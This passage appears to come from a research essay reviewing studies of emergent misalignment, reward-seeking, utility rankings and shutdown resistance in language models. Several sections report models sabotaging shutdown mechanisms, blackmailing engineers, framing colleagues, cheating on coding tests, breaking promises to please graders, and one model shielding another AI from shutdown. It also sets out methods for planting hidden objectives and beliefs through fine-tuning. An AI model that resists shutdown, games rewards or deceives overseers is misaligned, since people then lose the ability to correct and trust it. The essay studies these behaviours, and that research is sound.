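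Failing to find a general objective is weak evidence that a model has none. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator searched 56 models for planted behaviours that the models rarely disclosed when asked. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

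Planting an objective in a language model shows that the model can have this structure, but not that ordinary training produces it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026) reported a broad change that nobody had planted. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice.

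The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance (as noted in Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

Two control experiments help explain the effect. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Training a model to write insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that a legitimate request explains the code without implying bad intentions, whereas the original examples look like the work of a malicious assistant.

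The contrast is less clear in some other models. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on each dataset. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the original examples and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the educational ones. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement based on how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers.

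### Features for bad characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced similar misbehaviour in GPT-4o by training it on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after this training. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active and tested the effect of strengthening each one.

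The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. The web documents they linked to these features often contained stories about villains and domination.

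These features suggest that a model can already represent a bad character before narrow training begins. Nadaf tested this by having Qwen read the same response after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's activity therefore reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subject areas, including code and sport, and compared the main directions in which the activity differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, these directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

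Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the narrow behaviour doesn't depend entirely on this general disposition. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If the model had written insecure code only because of a general malice, removing the malice should have stopped it. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because the model retrained on secure code also had direct practice at writing better code.

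Nadaf's experiment suggests the opposite. When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. The narrow behaviour the training was supposed to teach disappeared too. This could mean that the model learns to give bad advice by becoming a worse character in general. But blocking those directions may also have removed something the model needs to learn to give bad advice at all. Nadaf also tried to remove the general disposition from finished models by editing their weights, but it survived, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing it would also remove narrow behaviour the model had already learned.

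### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice could stay helpful about everything else, but it would have to learn both to give bad advice and to do so only about medicine. If the model already has a general feature that makes bad advice more likely, training can fit the examples by strengthening that feature, without teaching the model to limit the bad advice to medicine. This resembles the argument that one general goal takes fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones.

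Anna Soligo and colleagues compared a broad solution with a narrow one and found that the broad one was more stable and more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the model fitted the training examples equally well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the broad solution as the one fine-tuning learns by default. Because a narrow solution also exists, fitting the training examples doesn't require a model to misbehave broadly.

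In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. They found no run that learned the advice as well as another run did and also behaved much better on other questions. All of these runs used the same examples, so the result doesn't show what effect different examples would have had.

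Reinforcement learning can produce the broad change too. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers in one subject at a time, and it became misaligned in others. The only feedback on each answer was a number, which carries much less information than a written example. They take the result as evidence that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

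Narrow training might change a model broadly because the examples serve as evidence about what kind of character the model is supposed to be. Or the broad change might be a side effect, because some of the weights that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than combining the separate changes would explain. This fits the first explanation better, because bad advice about both medicine and money is better evidence of a bad adviser than twice as much bad advice about medicine, which might come from someone who just doesn't know medicine.

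### When cheating on tests spreads

Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learn to earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied its wider effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to cheating. For instance, a program could signal success and exit before any test had run. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research.

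The researchers then tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. They think models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. As with the security class, the same narrow behaviour had different effects depending on what it implied about the model.

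*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment. Their models learned to cheat consistently, but the broader misbehaviour was uneven. The table gives the rates of misbehaviour in two scenarios for two versions of Olmo, an open model, that had learned about the cheats from documents. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the other, it worked for a trading firm and could invent a violation by a human colleague to expand its own role.

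| Model | Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions | Tried to stop the monitoring | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

These rates don't seem to fit a goal of causing harm whenever possible. A goal of gaining influence would fit them somewhat better, since framing the colleague gives the AI a larger role. To test this, one could change the scenario so that the firm will expand the AI's role whether or not it frames the colleague. If the model still frames the colleague, it is probably not doing so to gain influence. Some of the misbehaviour may also be unrelated to cheating, because a comparison version of Olmo 7B that had no opportunity to cheat became slightly more misaligned too.

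In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalised model often cheated while writing as though it were trying to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the cheat, and broad misalignment was more common. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, although the penalty may also have reduced misalignment by limiting how much the model changed.

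In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread of misalignment and the benefit of inoculation in Llama 3.3 70B, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tested whether a belief could replace the inoculation prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described cheating favourably, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more leniently.

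But when this model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment while changing what the model said about it. A model's stated values are therefore a poor guide to which general disposition its narrow training will strengthen.

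### Training on reasons

Developers can also try to make good behaviour generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from behaving badly in honeypots, which are tests set in fictional scenarios. In one test, an AI system learns from emails that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail the engineer. Other tests let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

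The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests.

| Additional training | Text used (tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
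| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the reasons for the right action helped much more than showing the action, which helped only a little. The advice examples are notable because they differ so much from the tests. In the examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on imitations of the tests.

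In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training, so the subject matter of the advice alone did little to reduce misbehaviour.

The model evidently learned something broader than a rule against blackmail, but the reasons it gives may not be why it avoids blackmail. The reasons in the training examples were explanations written for the user. Training on them could have strengthened a conscientious character that both writes such explanations and behaves well, without either causing the other. One test is to change whether the reasons apply. If the model withholds private information because revealing it would wrong the person concerned, it should be willing to reveal it when that person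 has given permission.

Other results suggest that the model's character matters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a honeypot when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. They also reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. But models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

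The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

### A goal, a persona, a set of habits or a context

A model trained on insecure code may have acquired a general goal of causing harm, and may write insecure code as a means to that goal. At least three other explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

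| What training strengthened | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| A general goal of causing harm | The model does whatever it expects to cause harm, and stops when it learns that an action no longer does |
| A persona | The model acts and describes itself as a certain character would |
| A cluster of correlated habits | Behaviours that went together in earlier training increase together, even if they serve no common purpose |
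| A disposition tied to a context | The model behaves badly when the prompt resembles the narrow training data |

Most studies of emergent misalignment look at answers to single questions. A harmful answer, such as a recommendation to rob a bank, doesn't show that the model chose it for its effects. The scenario with the human trader is better evidence, because the model has to take steps towards a result. But the scenario also suggests the motive and supplies the opportunity, so a model that merely continues the story might take the same steps. A more direct test would be to tell a model trained on insecure code that reviewers will catch every security hole and that the system will be stronger because of it. If the model writes insecure code to cause harm, it should now write secure code.

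A persona could explain the range of misbehaviour without any of it being a means to anything else. It would cause both the insecure code and the praise for Nazis, and neither would depend on the other. The model could still have goals, since a model playing a villain may also pursue what the villain wants. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models that Wang and colleagues trained.

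However, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this character is not always consistent. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code identified only 14% of its most harmful answers as its own.

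A model playing a villain might lie about being one, so these self-descriptions don't rule out a persona. But a preliminary analysis found that the models represented harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently, which makes a single character less likely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful training partly erodes a model's ability to tell characters apart. When models trained on harmful data answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again.

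Correlated habits would explain why the misbehaviour differs so much between models. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its factual accuracy, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did reduce it.

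Jose and Stastny created such a correlation through training. They first trained Llama on about 19,000 documents that described cheating models as favouring consequentialist answers, which judge actions by their results. When they then trained it to cheat on coding tests, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither kind of training had much effect alone. Cheating on tests is not a means to judging actions by their results, so two behaviours can increase together without sharing a goal. Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of Alice and Bob had a similar effect, though in that case each policy linked its behaviours.

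Dubiński and colleagues provide the best evidence that a disposition can depend on context. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the person was bored on a road trip.

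They found the same pattern with insecure code. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The misaligned answers it gave to those prompts were harmful in many ways unrelated to code. So a disposition can affect many kinds of behavior but appear only in certain contexts.

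This also makes Betley and colleagues' control less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the control's data, insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons. The model behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar after further safety training on conversations. Misalignment disappeared in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

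Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using a prompt that instructed it to lie. When they later used this prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples also reduced the effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, which may be why inoculation worked so well for them.

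A disposition that appears only in certain contexts might still come from a general one. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's character, a lasting internal disposition, from the persona it displays. On this view, a misaligned character could stay hidden until a prompt activates it.

Some triggers, however, seem to depend on wording more than meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data, under a prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never said their name was Hitler without that prompt, but nearly always did with it, as long as the question also used the unusual formatting of the biographical examples. Some also did so when the prompt told them never to adopt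 an unexpected character. If the models had adopted the persona to follow the instruction, the opposite instruction should have stopped them.

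## Tests for a general goal behind a language model's choices

Researchers gave unusual training to the models that took on Hitler's persona or exploited reward models. Developers also want to know about general goals that nobody installed on purpose. A model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks might do well at all of them because it has a general goal of getting reward. It might also have picked up stable priorities or a goal of staying switched on.

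### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might write good code and keep its promises for unrelated reasons, or it might do both because it expects good code and kept promises to score well. As long as the scoring rewards what developers want, the two kinds of model behave alike.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents a grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward without considering the grader doesn't count.

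The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a model may disbelieve an odd claim, or may recognise the test. When the researchers put a grader's preference and a user's preference in the prompt, a model sometimes sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this. A reward-seeker can therefore look loyal to users. The researchers instead trained the beliefs into the model:

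1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, which described the grader as preferring double quotes. They generated as many that described another authority, such as users, as preferring single quotes.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on all these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
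4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotes.

If the first copy used double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency to use double quotes would affect both copies and cancel out. The researchers gave each authority the same amount of text, with similar tone and structure. The documents never described how an AI responds to these preferences, because the model could then have imitated that AI.

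An earlier version of the method, which used only one authority, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, assumed the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that cares only about users might adopt whatever the grader rewards because it assumes users want it too. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

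A rate that is already near 100% has little room to rise, so most of the results use log-odds:

gap = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

Here p is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, and q is how often it uses that style when the other authority prefers it. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is larger (0.70) than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.41).

The design partly resembles Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiment. In both, the researchers used training outside the task to change what the subject had learned, then observed its behaviour without any new reward that could retrain it. The copy with swapped preferences serves as the control group. Adams and Dickinson made the food unpleasant, but Højmark and colleagues left the value of reward alone and changed which behaviour led to it. This is the change in the left-hand column of the table of predictions.

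### What the reward tests found

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each version had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that training had moved this version towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which authority it ultimately favours.

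The researchers then tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

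Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent needs a certain tool to finish its work, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
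| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A test in which the agent could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. It kept its word most of the time only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, as we would expect if it kept promises to get the grader's approval.

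The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned cheating, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit test files. Like the model with a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, they took up new habits after learning that those habits would score well.

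One rival explanation is that a model recalls facts about graders more easily while coding. In one published example, the late o3 checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. A model might then follow the grader's preference only because it had forgotten the leadership's. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternatives, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the growth. Reward-seeking remains the best explanation, but the evidence of growth comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks.

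A model can also act on its beliefs about graders without mentioning them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic, which found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model used the representation to earn reward, unless the suppression also damaged some other ability.

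A schemer that seeks approval to protect some other goal would respond to the documents in the same way, so none of this shows that a model wants reward for its own sake. Redwood Research also describes a possible AI that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. When all the reward comes at the end of a task, as is common for language models, this AI behaves just like one that wants reward for the whole task. To test whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal, researchers could convince it that the grader will still score its work but that nobody will use the score for training or deployment. A model that wants high scores for their own sake would still have a reason to please the grader, but a schemer would not.

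*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) includes a related check on models whose reinforcement learning rewarded misbehaviour. In one prompt, a supposed grader asks for complete answers and promises low scores for caution. Other versions change the wording or the grader's name, or add that the grader is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. A model that misbehaves to earn a score should stop when it believes nobody is scoring it. A model that merely reacts to familiar wording should continue when the grader is off duty but stop when the wording changes.

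### One ranking of outcomes

A language model's choices might instead express a single system of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They drew the pairs from 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

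They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. In their version, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

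These utility functions predicted choices better as models got larger. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each preference. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

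One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues bears directly on whether narrow goals derive from general ones. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. Suppose one start has a 70% chance of the good ending and the other has 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starts only as means should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

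This is some evidence that models value situations according to where they usually lead. But a model could learn from ordinary text to rate such situations highly without working out their consequences each time, just as the maze agent stores a value of 9 for gems. A stronger test would be to tell the model that, in this case, the promising start can't lead to the good ending, and see whether it still prefers that start.

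### How stable the rankings are

The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about pairs of countries with and without a neutral answer. The model favoured some countries over others when it had to choose, but answered "No preference" for every pair when it could. Developers may have taught the model to give the neutral answer, so this doesn't prove that it is indifferent. But a ranking that appears only when the model has to choose is weak evidence of a goal that would direct its behaviour in other situations.

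Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under rewording, reordering and translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues instead varied the task a model was doing when it chose. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

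Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the rankings extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements. A model passed if, against the same statement, it chose each version at least as often as any worse one. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1% of the time. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better, but letting a model reason first usually helped.

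The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better one about 97% of the time when comparing two directly. The test is strict, because a dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, so the results suggest that they have rough priorities but not precise utilities.

### Why a consistent ranking is not enough

A perfectly stable ranking would not show that narrow goals derive from a general one, and neither do the maze agents' consistent choices among 24 objects. Suppose Ana and Ben both consistently prefer salad to soup and soup to toast. Ana wants whichever is healthiest, while Ben just likes the three foods in that order. If they learn that the salad dressing is mostly sugar, Ana may move salad to the bottom of her list, while Ben has no reason to change his.

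An inconsistent ranking would not rule out a general goal either. If Ana often misjudges which foods are healthy, she may choose apples over bread, bread over cheese, and cheese over apples, even though she is trying to eat healthily each time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

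| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won | Model and task pairs with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Promising a high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

If these models wrote well to bring about outcomes they valued, they should have written better when promised outcomes they ranked higher. The promised outcome made no detectable difference to their writing, even though they could write better when urged to.

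The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. But they did not ignore consequences altogether. When success would fund something harmful, their work beat work done with no funding at stake only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had chosen causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so this could be a narrow reluctance to help with harm. In these tasks, the ranking doesn't seem to have been the models' goal.

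### Models that resisted shutdown

Some models have appeared to act on a general goal of self-preservation. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working on the problems. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade found that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

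A model that resists shutdown while solving maths problems might have a goal of surviving, or it might be trying to finish the problems because it is unclear which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes tests meant to separate these explanations, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately did what the shutdown required. Saving its answers first or looking through files counted as resistance.

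| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The model must finish the problems; no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

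When Gemini resisted despite being told to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the two clearest sets of instructions, and in every run where the shutdown came after the task. The clearest instructions changed more than the order of priority, because they also told the model to keep requesting the next problem. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown.

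The last row of the table is the most useful for our question. If a model avoids shutdown only to finish its task, it should stop once the task is done, and all three models did. The other rows are less decisive, because a model with a goal of surviving but a stronger goal of following instructions would also comply when the instructions are clear. Gemini may also not have expected to be wiped. In 89% of the cases where it resisted despite advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

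A commenter on the post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what safety researchers worry about. An AI doesn't need a separate desire to survive if it can work out that almost any task requires it to keep running. A reply distinguished this from a general tendency towards self-preservation, produced by training, that would appear even when no task was at stake. The objection is still a good reason not to find the result very reassuring, because an instrumental goal can be dangerous and can apply to many tasks even if the model works it out anew each time.

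In Palisade's later tests, stricter instructions mostly reduced models' resistance to shutdown, but xAI's Grok 4 went from resisting 93% of the time to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own. They concluded that this test environment can't reliably reveal a mild preference for survival, because models are too sensitive to wording in it.

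Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI with which it had interacted well. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts didn't emphasise completing assigned tasks, so it is harder than in some earlier experiments to attribute the behaviour to confusion about a task's importance. The behaviour also isn't self-preservation. Giving the other AI a secure backup would help show whether Gemini was trying to prevent that AI's loss.

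### Comparing the tests

These methods differ mainly in whether they change something that a narrow goal might depend on.

| Method | What the researchers changed | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive beliefs | What the model believes the grader rewards | The behaviour depends partly on the grader's expected approval | Whether the model wants approval for its own sake |
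| Ranking outcomes | Which options the model compares | The choices fit a common scale | Why the model values each outcome |
| Rewriting shutdown instructions | The priority of the instructions, and whether the task is finished | The resistance depends on an unfinished task or unclear instructions | Whether the model also has a weaker goal of surviving |

Giving copies of a model contrasting beliefs could also improve the shutdown test, where rewording the instructions may reveal to the model what the experimenter wants. Researchers could train one copy on documents in which unfinished tasks resume after a shutdown and another on documents in which they are lost, then give both copies the original, unclear instructions. If the model avoids shutdown only to finish the task, the copy trained to expect tasks to resume should allow the shutdown more often. If both copies resist equally, and both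 recall what they learned about shutdowns when the warning comes, they are probably not resisting in order to finish the task.
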